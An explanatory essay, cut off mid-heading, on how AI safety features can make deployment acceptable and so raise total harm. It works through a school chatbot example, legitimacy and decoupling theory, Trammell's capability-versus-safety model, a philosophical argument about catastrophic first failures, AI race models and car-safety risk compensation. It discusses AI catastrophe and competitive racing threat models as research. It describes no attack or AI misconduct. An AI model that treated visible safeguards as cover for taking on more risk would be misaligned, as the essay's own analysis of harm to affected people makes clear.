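# When AI safety features justify wider deployment instead of reducing harm

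## What it means for a safeguard to legitimize deployment

A safeguard is any feature, test, rule or review added to an AI system to make it less harmful. It can also make people more willing to use the system, and the extra use can cancel the benefit. Suppose a company sells a homework chatbot. At a school of a thousand pupils, fifty use it at home. Over a year, it gives four in every hundred users a seriously harmful answer, such as tips on eating less and hiding it from parents, so two pupils a year get one. The school refuses to buy the chatbot. Then the company adds a filter that cuts the rate to one in a hundred, and the head teacher agrees to give every pupil an account. Each user's risk is now a quarter of what it was, but the number of pupils who get a seriously harmful answer rises from two a year to ten.

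Harm per use is the expected harm from one use of a system, where a "use" can be any unit that suits the case. Here it is one pupil's use over a year. Total harm is harm per use multiplied by the number of uses. The filter lowered harm per use, but the purchase raised the number of uses by a larger factor, so total harm rose. Whether the pupils are worse off also depends on the displaced harm, which is the harm that would have come from whatever the chatbot replaces. If the 950 new users would otherwise have turned to a rival chatbot that gives two in a hundred a harmful answer, nineteen of them would have received one anyway, and the purchase reduced harm overall. If they would have used a textbook, the purchase increased harm, though the chatbot may teach algebra better.

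Deployment means how widely people use a system, for what tasks, and with how much capability and freedom to act. In the second year the school might have the chatbot comment on essays about pupils' family lives, or the company might swap in a more capable model. In the third year the school might let the chatbot write to parents without a teacher reading the message first. Each of these steps can raise the harm per use that the filter had lowered, even though no new pupil has joined. An inspector who counted accounts would miss all of them.

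The head teacher knew neither the old rate nor the new one. She acted on perceived risk, the harm per use that people believe a system causes. Perceived risk can fall more than actual risk, or fall when actual risk has not changed. It can also stay the same while actual risk falls, as when a company retrains its model and tells nobody. A school that has never used the product can respond only to a visible safeguard, one it knows about.

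### Effect, not motive

A substantive safeguard lowers total harm after everyone has adjusted to it, while a legitimating safeguard mainly makes deployment acceptable. If the pupils would otherwise have used textbooks, the filter is mostly a legitimating safeguard, even if nobody at the company intended that. The engineers may have built it because they worried about eating disorders, and it works as they promised. Conversely, a sales department that cares only about the school contract may pay for a filter good enough to protect everyone. The definitions depend on effects because outsiders can seldom check motives, and the pupils come to the same harm whatever the motives were. Calling a safeguard "legitimating" is therefore not an accusation, unlike calling it "safetywashing", which means presenting something as progress in safety when it is not.

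A safeguard can both legitimize deployment and reduce total harm. If the filter had cut the rate to one in a thousand, the school would still have bought the chatbot, and one pupil a year would get a harmful answer instead of two. Which of these a filter does also depends on where it is used. At another school, where all thousand pupils already use the chatbot at home, the original filter cuts the number who get a harmful answer from forty to ten.

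### Legitimacy and decoupling

Sociologists who study organisations generally use "legitimacy" in the sense Suchman (1995) gave it in *Managing Legitimacy*, as a "generalized perception or assumption" that what an entity does is "desirable, proper, or appropriate" by society's norms and beliefs. Suchman distinguished three forms. Pragmatic legitimacy rests on the audience's self-interest, as when the filter spares the head teacher complaints from parents. Moral legitimacy rests on approval, as when people approve of the filter because a school ought to protect children and the filter appears to do so. Cognitive legitimacy comes when people take a thing for granted, as they might once every school in the district has a chatbot and people no longer think of having one as a choice.

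Legitimacy differs from popularity. *Organizational Legitimacy* (Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues, 2016), a review chapter that Suchman co-wrote, dropped "desirable" from the definition of legitimacy because the word invited confusion with status and reputation, and kept only perceived appropriateness. By this definition, a chatbot can be legitimate even if nobody admires it, as long as buying one looks like a normal thing for a school to do.

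Appropriateness matters commercially because most people will deal only with organisations they regard as legitimate. Deephouse and colleagues observe that many people who happily buy state lottery tickets would never bet with a bookie, even at much better odds. Their forestry example is closer to the school. British Columbia decided to give access to timber only to contractors who could show that they and their subcontractors met acceptable safety standards. Such a rule may well make logging safer, but it also makes safety procedures a condition of access, and the chapter does not report how injuries changed.

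Legitimate organisations also face fewer questions. Deephouse and colleagues distinguish organisations that an audience has recently examined and found "proper" from those it has "accepted" without re-examining them, and they consider the accepted ones more secure. An audience often accepts an organisation because someone else, such as a state agency, has examined it. They add in a footnote that regulators may give some prominent organisations only pro forma scrutiny. A school might then rely on an inspectorate that had itself relied on the company's reputation.

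Because legitimacy depends on what people believe, it can fail to reflect what an organisation does. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations win support by adopting the departments, professions and procedures that society expects of them, whether or not the procedures work. Because close inspection would expose the procedures that don't work, organisations keep their formal structure separate from the daily work, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling, and count activity instead of results. "Hospitals treat, not cure, patients," they wrote, so a hospital that counts treatments can look successful in a year when few patients recover. On this account, accrediting agencies and boards of trustees take credentials at face value because trust is more comfortable than inspection. Meyer and Rowan did not consider this fraud. They thought such good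 faith might even be the most reasonable way to get people's best efforts, and they took no position on whether decoupled organisations serve society worse overall. They presented their claims as a theory for others to test.

*From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) distinguishes two forms of decoupling. In policy–practice decoupling, an organisation does not follow its own rule. For example, a chatbot company promises that a person reads every flagged conversation, but nobody does. In means–ends decoupling, the organisation follows the rule but does not get the promised result. A person does read every flagged conversation, but the software flags swear words and misses the dieting tips. Bromley and Powell argued that means–ends decoupling had become more common and more consequential than policy–practice decoupling, as demands for accountability push organisations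 to follow their stated policies. They expected it to make internal structures ever more complicated, keep organisations in perpetual reform, and divert resources from core goals.

Athanasopoulou, Marti and colleagues (2024), in *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling*, give Nestlé as an example. The company made a real effort to monitor and remedy child labour in its supply chain, including through local training, but many years later the system had still not substantially reduced child labour on cocoa farms. Their own study compared four multinationals using 81 interviews and 70 documents. The two companies whose social programmes mostly achieved their aims found out what was happening at each site and adapted their practices to it, while the two that did worse standardised their practices across the company. The sample is small, and the researchers judged success largely by the perceptions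 of managers and beneficiaries. If the pattern holds, though, it complicates outside checks on safeguards, because local experiments are harder for outsiders to evaluate, as Athanasopoulou and colleagues point out.

The school's filter involves neither kind of decoupling, because the company installed what it promised and the filter cut harm per use as intended. Total harm rose because of what the school did next. An audit that checks only for broken promises and ineffective measures would therefore rightly pass the filter, but it would not show whether more pupils will come to harm.

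### Whose behaviour changes

A safeguard can change how four groups behave. Users may ask the filtered chatbot about things they would once have taken to a doctor, or stop checking its answers. Buyers, such as the school, may buy a product they had refused. Regulators and the public may lose interest. For example, an education ministry might shelve a planned restriction, and parents might stop writing letters. The developer's own managers, reassured by the filter, may approve a more capable model for release or let the current one act without supervision.

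Organisation theory supports including the developer in this list. Deephouse and colleagues count people inside an organisation among those who judge its legitimacy, and Meyer and Rowan thought that decoupled organisations depend as much on the confidence of their own staff as on that of outsiders. The audiences also respond to different information. A user can learn from a bad answer, a ministry may see only a document that describes the filter, and the developer has test results that it may not show to anyone else. Evidence that users ignore a safeguard is therefore a poor guide to whether it sways a regulator.

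### Three views of the problem

Some critics think that talk of "safe AI" makes harmful business look respectable. In *AI Safety* (2024), Deepak P, a computer scientist at Queen's University Belfast, examined what governments and companies meant by AI safety after the summits and orders of late 2023, and found that they mostly meant software that works as expected, resists attackers and does no visible harm. This definition misses harm that the victim cannot see. If a system rejects a job applicant for reasons that track race or gender and gives no explanation, the applicant has nothing on which to base a complaint. Transparency about code, training data, a system's built-in objectives or the grounds for each decision would help, but Deepak P found that participants in the safety debate asked for hardly any of it. The American executive order of 2023, for example, had developers share safety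 results with the government, not the public. On this view, racist predictive policing, discriminatory insurance pricing and poverty pay set by gig-work algorithms could all pass as "safe AI" under a "veneer of safety". The argument shows that a narrow definition leaves room for such abuse, but not that any police force or insurer bought a system because of a safety label. Critics already call the three example systems harmful, and no one had certified them as safe.

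Other writers accept that the safety work is real but fear that it speeds deployment. In *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), Wei Dai, who writes on long-term risks from AI, distinguishes legible problems, which company leaders and policymakers understand, from illegible ones, which are too obscure or unfamiliar to hold anyone back. Dai argues that these decision-makers are unlikely to deploy a system, or allow others to, while legible problems look unsolved. Solving a legible problem therefore removes a reason to wait, so the powerful system arrives sooner and less time remains for the illegible problems. Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems may have low or even negative value for preventing catastrophe, and that making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it.

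The argument assumes that leaders would delay deployment until visible safety problems were solved. One commenter under Dai's post called this the "halt assumption" and doubted it, noting that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with Elon Musk's company xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok had its "MechaHitler" episode. If visible problems do not stop deployment, solving them cannot hasten it, and safety work is simply good. Dai also presents a counterargument he attributes to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, that solving the obscure problems may require solving the plain ones first, in which case people must work on today's models to learn how to handle later ones. Both replies dispute how often the conditions of Dai's argument hold, not its logic. That probably varies with the decision-maker, since the head teacher in the invented example waited for a filter while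 the Pentagon, by the commenter's account, waited for little.

A third view is that the purpose of safety is to produce systems that people use because they are safer. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI defines safety as "the practice of enabling AI's positive impacts by mitigating the negative ones". On that definition, the school's purchase is the point of the filter, and the pupils who learn algebra count along with the ten who come to harm. *Planning for AGI and beyond* goes further and argues that deployment itself improves safety, because releasing less powerful systems first lets people learn from mistakes while the mistakes are small. OpenAI sells these systems and so has an interest in both arguments, but they are still good arguments for ordinary harms. The benefits of wider use can outweigh the added harm, so a rise in total harm does not by itself prove that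 the school chose wrongly. The arguments are weaker for the largest harms, because a catastrophe is not a small mistake that people can learn from. *Hello World*, a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, repeats the definition and adds that the company treats the risks of superintelligent systems as potentially catastrophic.

### Evidence from outside AI

All three views depend on how much people would have used a system without the safeguard. This is hard to know because developers seldom release the same product with and without a filter and publish what buyers did. Evidence from older fields can partly fill the gap. Research on risk compensation, which means taking more risk because one is or feels better protected, provides evidence mainly about users. Research on eco-labels, which tell shoppers that a product does less damage to the environment, provides evidence about buyers. The worry with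 eco-labels, as with filters, is that each purchase does less damage but people may buy more. Research on voluntary codes, which companies adopt without a legal duty, provides evidence about regulators, the public and the companies themselves.

None of these is a close match for AI. A driver who speeds up because the car has better brakes could be hurt in a crash, but the head teacher who buys the chatbot is not the person its dieting tips could harm. A labelled packet of coffee stays the same after it is sold, whereas a developer can change the model behind a familiar product overnight. If a voluntary code covers factory emissions, for example, outsiders can in principle measure them and compare them with those of factories that never signed. Some AI codes deal with catastrophes that have not happened yet, so there are no past cases to judge them against.

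## How a safer system can lead to more total harm

Total harm is N × r, where N is the number of uses of a system and r is the harm per use. If a safeguard cuts r by a share s and nobody changes their behaviour, total harm falls by the same share. But if use grows by a factor of 1/(1 − s), total harm returns to its original level. This break-even factor is 1.67 for a 40 percent cut, 4 for a 75 percent cut and 10 for a 90 percent cut. At the school, the break-even factor was 4, and use grew twentyfold.

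Drug researchers also treat total harm as the amount of use multiplied by the harm per unit used. Marlatt (1996), in *Harm Reduction: Come as You Are*, quoted a public health working group that thought policymakers had concentrated on the amount of use and should pay more attention to the harm per unit. Lowering either factor reduces total harm if the other stays the same. But when a drug becomes less harmful, more people may try it, fewer may quit, and some who had quit may start again, and the same may happen with a less harmful chatbot.

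How much use grows depends on how strongly people respond to perceived risk, p. A simple assumption is that use varies as p^(−ε), so that when perceived risk falls by 1 percent, use rises by about ε percent. If people perceive the risk accurately, p equals r and total harm varies as r^(1−ε). If ε is below 1, a safer system does less total harm, though the reduction is smaller than it would be if use stayed constant. If ε is exactly 1, the growth in use cancels the effect of the safeguard, and if ε is above 1, total harm rises.

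Mistaken beliefs can make a working safeguard increase total harm, even when people respond only weakly to risk. Suppose ε = 0.5 and a safeguard cuts harm per use by 40 percent. If people believe the true figure, use grows by a factor of 0.6^(−0.5), or 1.29, and total harm falls to 0.6 × 1.29 = 0.77 of its old level. That is a reduction of 23 percent instead of 40, a rebound of about 44 percent. If advertising persuades everyone that the cut is 90 percent, use grows by a factor of 0.1^(−0.5), or 3.16, and total harm rises to 0.6 × 3.16 = 1.90 times its old level. In this example, the benefit vanishes once people believe the cut is 64 percent. Underestimating a safeguard reduces the rebound. If people believe a real cut of 90 percent is only 40 percent, total harm falls by 87 percent, and a cut that nobody hears about keeps its full effect.

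Treating ε as constant is a simplification, because in practice use grows in steps as risk falls and eventually stops growing. At the school, when risk fell fourfold, use rose twentyfold, which gives an ε of about 2.2. A second fourfold cut in risk would have added no pupils, since every pupil already had an account.

### Displaced harm

Suppose a system is used N times, and each use causes harm r but avoids harm d by replacing an alternative. Net harm is then N × (r − d), so more use reduces net harm whenever r is smaller than d.

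Suppose a medical chatbot gives dangerous advice in 10 of every 1,000 conversations. A safeguard cuts this to 6, but users believe the cut is 90 percent, and weekly conversations rise from 1,000 to 3,162, as in the example above. Dangerous answers rise from 10 a week to 19. The net effect depends on where users would otherwise have gone for advice. If they would have followed a web forum whose advice is dangerous 8 times in 1,000, the chatbot added 2 dangerous answers a week before the safeguard and prevents about 6 after it. If they would have asked a pharmacist whose advice is dangerous once in 1,000, the chatbot added 9 a week before the safeguard and adds nearly 16 after it. The safeguard breaks even when the alternative's advice is dangerous a little over 4 times in 1,000, and it increases net harm when the alternative is safer than that.

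This calculation assumes that every user would otherwise have turned to the same alternative, which probably overstates the chatbot's benefit. People who started using it because of a safeguard were more cautious than those who used it without one, and may well have been asking the pharmacist before. A developer that measures displaced harm among its earliest users could therefore overestimate the benefit of later growth.

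The same dispute arises in tobacco policy. *Debunking the claim that abstinence is usually healthier for smokers than switching*, an article that defends low-risk nicotine products, accepts that lower risk will lead some people to use nicotine who otherwise would not. It argues that this is no reason to refuse the products, since a cure for lung cancer would also lead more people to smoke and nobody would refuse the cure. In the formula, a smoker who switches has a large displaced harm, while a new user who would have used nothing has none and adds a small r. Whether total harm falls depends on the number of people in each group and on how small r is. The cure also has benefits that a count of harms leaves out, such as the pleasure people take in smoking.

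### A developer that chooses how far to go

So far ε has been an assumption. The economist Philip Trammell (2024) built a model in which the response follows from what the developer wants. People outside the company do an amount S of safety work. The developer then chooses C, which is how capable the system is, how widely it is deployed, or both. The probability that the system does not cause a catastrophe, called survival, is e^(−C/S). This probability is 1 when C is 0 and falls as C grows, but more slowly if there has been more safety work.

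A catastrophe is worth 0 to the developer, and survival is worth C + k. Here k is the value of life without the system, and the model measures C by the value it adds. The developer therefore picks the C that maximises

e^(−C/S) × (C + k).

A small increase in C raises the prize, C + k, at a proportional rate of 1/(C + k) and lowers the chance of survival at a proportional rate of 1/S. The developer stops where the two rates are equal, at C = S − k. (If S is smaller than k, it builds nothing.) The chance of survival is then e^(−(1 − k/S)). As S grows, k/S shrinks, so for any positive k more safety work means a lower chance of survival. The table uses k = 1, and its last two columns cap C at 3.

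| Safety work, S | C chosen | Survival | C chosen, ceiling of 3 | Survival, ceiling of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 3 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.41 | 3 | 0.74 |

Without the ceiling, survival keeps falling towards 0.37. If the developer had held C at 1, raising S from 2 to 10 would have increased survival from 0.61 to 0.90. Instead, it raises C to 9. This choice is rational for the developer, because using the added safety to pursue a bigger prize raises its expected payoff from 1 to about 4 as S goes from 1 to 10. People who care more about survival than the developer does are worse off.

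Trammell compares the result to the effect of a price change. If a government subsidises carrots, it should expect people to buy more carrots, and they may buy fewer potatoes. Safety work acts like a subsidy on capability, because doubling S lets the developer have twice as much C at the same risk. The developer may then choose more capability and end up with a lower chance of survival.

The ceiling matters because few products offer unlimited benefits. Once S reaches 4, the developer has all the C it can use, and further safety work increases survival. But survival doesn't return to 0.61, its level when S was 2, until S reaches 6. Trammell thinks aeroplanes followed such a path. If they still crashed as often per flight as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and there would be fewer crashes than there are now. Early safety work increased the total number of crashes by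 making flying common. Later work made each flight much safer, and airlines had little reason to give up that gain by flying recklessly, which would save passengers only a few minutes and a little money.

Safety work backfires in this model only if two conditions hold. First, life without the system must be better than the catastrophe, because only then can k be positive. When k is 0, the developer's response exactly cancels the safety work, and when k is negative, survival improves. Second, the developer must be far below the level of C it would choose if safety were no concern, because otherwise it has little room to raise C. Trammell thinks heroin probably meets both conditions. It kills fewer people than alcohol, but if using it were only as harmful as drinking alcohol, so many more people might use it that it would eventually kill more.

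Some of the model's other assumptions matter less than they seem to. If survival is 1 − C²/S instead, a developer with k = 0 still exactly cancels the benefit of safety work, so survival stays at two thirds whatever S is. A developer that overestimates its safety work by a factor of two chooses C = 2S − k. With k = 1 and S = 4, that cuts survival from 0.47 to 0.17, but more safety work still lowers survival.

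The order of events matters more. If the developer has already committed to a value of C when outsiders add safety work, it can't raise C to compensate, so survival becomes more likely. In practice developers respond after a delay, and until they do the system is safer. A researcher who sees no response a month after publishing a safety method may therefore conclude too early that there will be none. Safety work that protects a modest system already on its way to release, but does little for a more powerful one, gives the developer less reason to switch to the more powerful system. Trammell expects compensation to be only partial in most fields and takes no position on its size in AI. Studies of drivers, who have had decades to adjust to safer cars, also mostly find less than full compensation.

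Critics of this model argue that if AI developers are not already holding back because of risk, making AI safer gives them no reason to deploy more. A commenter raised the same doubt about *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems*. Trammell largely agreed about the AI of 2024 but expected this to change once systems offer enormous benefits at a serious risk, because developers would then have a reason to hold back. Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to restrict access to its model Claude Mythos Preview suggests that at least one developer has reached that point.

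The critics also argue that when developers generally hold back, the greatest danger comes from the one that underestimates the risk and presses ahead. Much safety research, especially testing AI systems for dangerous abilities, gives developers a more accurate and more similar picture of the risk. This makes such a misjudgment less likely without making capability easier to achieve. The model therefore applies better to a filter or a training method than to a test that measures how dangerous a system still is.

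### The climber who is bound to fall

In Trammell's model, harm rises because somebody reacts to the safeguard. The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, describe how a safeguard could do damage even if nobody reacts. A woman is starting up a cliff, and an onlooker is certain that she will fall before she reaches the top. Barely off the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk cannot get her to the top, so it only turns a fall that would break a few bones into one that kills her. The philosophers think AI may be in the same position. It grows more powerful over time, and a safeguard that prevents a small accident now may only ensure that the first accident happens when AI can do far more damage. Their argument has four premises:

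1. AI will eventually fail badly, in an event that directly kills at least 10,000 people.
2. The more power AI has gained by the time of that first failure, the worse the expected state of the world.
3. With safeguards, the first failure will probably find AI at a higher level of power than it would without them.
4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

It follows that people should not provide the safeguards. Cappelen and colleagues offer this as a puzzle in which anyone who finds the conclusion absurd has to say which premise is false. They exempt most everyday precautions, such as sterilising a scalpel, because a scalpel does not become more dangerous the longer it goes without an accident.

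Optimists doubt that failure is certain because they think safety can improve faster than danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that every safeguard depends on fallible people or equipment, so its reliability has a limit. They add that near-perfect safety requires precision and destruction does not, just as hitting the centre of a dartboard is harder than hitting the wall. AI could help build the safeguards, but its power to harm would then grow along with its power to protect. A brief lapse in protection would be enough to cause a disaster, and a later lapse would cause a worse one.

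These answers make failure more likely, but the premise requires it to be certain, and whether it is depends on how quickly the risk falls. If the chance of failure stays at 1 percent a year, AI will eventually fail. If it starts at 10 percent and halves every year, the chance that AI never fails is about 81 percent. An optimist therefore needs safeguards that keep improving quickly, but they don't have to be perfect in any given year. Nobody knows whether they will improve that quickly. If failure isn't certain, the benefit of a safeguard that prevents some failures permanently and delays others has to be weighed against the greater harm from the delayed ones.

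A second group of critics want mitigation, meaning measures that limit the damage from a failure, like a net under the cliff. With good enough mitigation, a later failure need not be worse. Cappelen and colleagues reply that mitigation relies on the same fallible people and equipment as prevention, that repairing damage takes more precision than causing it, and that deaths cannot be undone. Mitigation may also change when failures happen. If some come earlier and others later, the extra damage from the later ones can outweigh the damage avoided by having the others earlier. But they concede that some measures both prevent failures and limit the damage. Handles fixed to the rock make the climb easier and give a falling climber something to grab, so fitting them may be a good idea even if she falls from higher up. An AI developer's power to shut a system down quickly might work the same way.

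Cappelen and colleagues use the term "holists" for people who object to judging a safeguard by the first failure alone. Suppose bombs will destroy a town of 30,000 people and a city of 400,000 whatever anyone does, and the police can save only a village of 2,000 that the bombers plan to attack first. Saving the village makes the first explosion fifteen times as deadly, yet 2,000 fewer people die overall. Cappelen and colleagues class this as an objection to the premise that safeguards raise AI's power at the first failure, but a holist can accept that premise. The example contradicts the preceding premise in the argument, because it shows that a worse first failure need not mean a worse world.

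The philosophers reply that with AI, nobody can be sure the later disasters will happen regardless. A small disaster might frighten people into precautions that prevent a large one, and a record without accidents might attract investment and make the large one happen sooner. Both replies reintroduce human reactions into an argument that seemed not to need them, so their strength depends on how investors and governments would behave.

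Other holists argue that a serious first failure would teach people more than a mild one. Cappelen and colleagues answer that if safeguards make one failure worse, they make the next one worse too, and that institutions may learn too slowly to keep up. Still others argue that AI's benefits before the disaster could outweigh the disaster. Cappelen and colleagues consider this a gamble because each benefit has a matching danger. An AI that can cure cancer, for example, might also design a virus. Their reply is fair if the disaster is human extinction, but it is weaker under their own definition of failure, since an event that kills 10,000 people is terrible but a widely used medical technology could save many more.

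### What competition adds

A developer without rivals can decide to use a new safeguard to be safer, but one with rivals may feel that it has to use the gain to move faster. Robert Trager, Allan Dafoe and others have built several models of such races. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes one in which each company trades off its system's safety against its performance, and better performance improves its chance of winning. A safety breakthrough makes every existing system safer, but it also lets companies build riskier systems than they would have dared to before, and competition can push them to do so until the safety benefit is gone.

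The effect stops when companies reach the highest performance they can afford, because they can no longer trade extra safety for performance. In the model, a breakthrough therefore does the most good among reckless companies, which are already at that limit, while cautious companies may use it to take more risk. Modeling Cooperation thinks the benefit will often shrink and could disappear, but calls a rise in total risk "highly unlikely to apply in practice". Total risk would rise only if the breakthrough helped at every level of performance and a particular formula decided who wins. Trammell's model assumes the first condition, which is one reason its results are so stark.

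Safety improvements can backfire more easily in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), which models two states racing to deploy a dangerous technology. In each period, a state can wait and learn more, deploy a weaker version that it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. Deploying the most powerful version improves a state's chance of winning, but it also raises the risk of a disaster that hurts both states. A disaster is worse for each state than losing the race. How much worse depends on the states' enmity, defined as how much each minds the other's victory.

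In one worked example, enmity is low and one state is ahead. When the powerful version carries a disaster risk above about 20 percent at each attempt, the states can settle on deploying nothing while one is ahead and only the weaker version if the other catches up. Between about 17 and 20 percent, the leading state deploys the weaker version, and both would deploy the powerful one if they drew level. Below about 17 percent, both deploy the most powerful version they can at every stage. Research that cuts the risk from 21 percent to 16 can therefore raise the chance that the race ends in disaster. Once both states are already deploying the most powerful version they can, further safety research lowers that chance. Bitter enemies reach that point at higher levels of risk, so safety research is more likely to help them than to help mild rivals. The percentages depend on numbers the researchers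 chose for illustration and on the assumption that the states always settle on the safest stable arrangement available.

Stafford and colleagues found that a close race can be safer than one with a clear leader, because a trailing state may gamble on deploying early when enmity is high and its technology is good enough to give it a chance. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) found that states compete less when they learn they are far apart in strength, but may sacrifice safety to win when they learn they are level.

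Models of competing companies describe other pressures. UChicago News, in *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, reported on a model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn in which each firm spends a larger share of its resources on speed and a smaller share on safety as more firms enter the race. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) examines the effect of cheaper computing power. Firms can spend the saving on safety or on performance, so the effect depends partly on which improves faster with more computing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, described in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), two firms race forever if the risk of disaster is low but cannot keep racing if it is high. If that is right, a safeguard that lowers the shared risk could allow a race to continue that would otherwise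 have stopped.

People do not always behave as such models predict, and one experiment observed how they behaved in a simple race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants online, with each playing a company developing a technology. In every round, a player chose Safe, which moved the company forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it one and a half steps and paid more immediately. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. The player in front at the end won a prize worth £2 but might then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback grew with the share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

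The main analysis covered 338 people. The researchers had predicted in advance that players would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but about 56 percent of choices were Unsafe in both groups. In the group with a maximum risk of 10 percent, 64 percent of choices were Unsafe, which is a small amount of risk compensation. A player with the average share of Unsafe choices faced a setback risk of about 33 percent in the 60 percent group and 6 percent in the 10 percent group, so more reckless play offset only a small part of the added safety. An ε of about 0.08 would produce the same result. One explanation is that most players were barely limiting their Unsafe choices even at the higher risk levels. The comparison with the 10 percent group is also weaker than it looks, because the researchers added that group later and recruited it from a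 different mix of countries.

A rival's behaviour predicted Unsafe choices better than the level of risk did. After adjusting for who was ahead, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high when the opponent had chosen Unsafe in the previous round as when the opponent had chosen Safe. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe choices, is weaker. That link is statistically significant only when the analysis accounts for each player's first move. Both findings come from analyses the researchers had not planned in advance. The stakes were also only a few pounds, and a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone. Still, if rivals copy one another's risks, a safeguard that leads one company to speed up may also affect companies that never adopted it.

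A safety warning can also prompt a rival to move faster. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that finds solid evidence that its system has a dangerous ability and must decide whether to publish that evidence. A warning lets defenders prepare, for example by repairing vulnerable software. But dangerous abilities turn up more often in advanced projects, so a warning is also a sign that the laboratory may be ahead, and a rival may respond by speeding up its own research. Laboratories with a valuable lead have the most to lose from this, so they stay silent more often.

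Warnings still reduce the risk of an accident in Ding's model when the laboratory's only reward for publishing them is protection from an accident that would also hurt it. The laboratory has to pay for checking the evidence and accept more competition, so it publishes only if the warning prevents more harm than the rival's response adds. If it also receives outside rewards, such as subsidies or good publicity, it may publish warnings that add more harm than they prevent. In a worked example with invented numbers, each warning lowers the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points through better defences and raises it by 4 if the rival speeds up. Warnings therefore reduce the risk as long as the rival speeds up in response to fewer than three in four. With a moderate reward, the rival speeds up in response to 61 percent of warnings and they lower the risk slightly, but with a larger reward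 it does so for all of them and they raise the risk.

If laboratories can report privately to defenders as well as publicly, the rival in the example with the moderate reward responds to only 8 percent of public warnings, and the total reduction in accident risk is more than six times as large as with public reporting alone. More of the dangerous findings reach the people who can act on them because the advanced laboratories can report them privately.

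Ding's real example is Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. Anthropic restricted access and started a project to help defenders fix the flaws. Soon afterwards, OpenAI expanded the restricted-access programme for cybersecurity work that it had begun in February. Ding notes that public records cannot show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release plans. Ding also notes that Anthropic had published test scores alongside the warning, so a rival did not need to infer its progress from the warning alone.

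## Risk compensation: how people behave when they feel protected

In the second half of the 1960s, the US government began to require safety equipment in new cars. According to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, new cars had to have padded dashboards, dual brakes, a seat belt for everyone in the car, windscreens that were harder to penetrate, and steering columns that absorbed some of the force of a crash. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would have been 20 percent higher without such devices, but this estimate rested on the assumption that people would drive the safer cars exactly as they had driven the old ones. Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, thought people would drive more aggressively in the safer cars. His 1975 article is still the usual starting point for research on risk compensation.

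### Peltzman's claim and its critics

Peltzman's driver trades safety for "driving intensity", meaning speed, thrills and saved time. In a safer car, each bit of intensity adds less risk, so the driver takes more of it. LibreTexts' *Automobile Safety Regulation* models this with a driver who picks an accident risk x to maximise (1 − x) × Sx, where S is how safe the car is and Sx is the intensity the driver gets at that risk. The best x is one half whatever S is, so this driver offsets the whole safety improvement, as Trammell's developer does when k is 0. A driver with other tastes would keep some of the added safety, and only data can show which kind of driver is more common.

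Peltzman fitted an equation to US road deaths from 1947 to 1965, using factors such as income, alcohol consumption and the share of young drivers. He then projected it forward to 1972 and compared the projection with actual deaths. Total deaths were about what the equation predicted, but fewer car occupants and more pedestrians had died than predicted, and there were more non-fatal accidents. A comparison between states did not show the same shift in deaths from occupants to pedestrians. The finding he stated most confidently was that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate" (quoted in Fraser Institute's *Regulation*, 2023). In *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, a longer study from the same year, Peltzman (1975) was more cautious about the mechanism and called the evidence "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking".

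Such a projection depends on how the death rate would have changed without the rules. According to Maheshri and Winston (2026) in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, the US death rate fell by an average of 3 percent a year from 1920 to 2010, so it was falling long before the government regulated car design. If the rules had the effect the engineers expected, spread over the ten years or so it takes to replace most cars on the road, they would have sped up the decline by only about 2 percentage points a year. Small changes to the equation can hide an effect of that size or make one appear where there is none. Graham and Garber (1984) re-examined the analysis in *Evaluating the effects of automobile safety regulation* and found that Peltzman's conclusion depended on such choices and that reasonable alternatives implied the rules had saved lives.

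Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, objected to the data and to the idea that drivers have a "demand for risk". His *Automobile Safety Regulations and Death Reductions in the United States* (1981) avoided the projection and instead used records of 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes between 1975 and 1978, adjusting for vehicle type and age. Cars built to the federal standards had substantially fewer occupant deaths per mile. They also had somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, motorcyclists and cyclists, whereas Peltzman's theory predicts more. Robertson estimated that the standards saved about 37,000 lives.

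Many studies of safety equipment, including some of the evidence against Peltzman, begin with police reports of crashes, so they can miss changes in how often people crash. Suppose that seat belts halved the chance of dying in a crash but made drivers crash twice as often. Deaths would stay the same, yet a researcher who looked only at crashes would conclude that belts halved the risk of dying. Maheshri and Winston think this flaw makes such studies unusable for policy, and that test tracks are no better, since drivers there have nothing to lose. They trust comparisons of whole states or car models more, although few policy changes allow a clean comparison. Their 2006 study with Fred Mannering found that riskier driving appeared to offset the technical benefits of early airbags and anti-lock brakes.

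### Seat belts and the people outside the car

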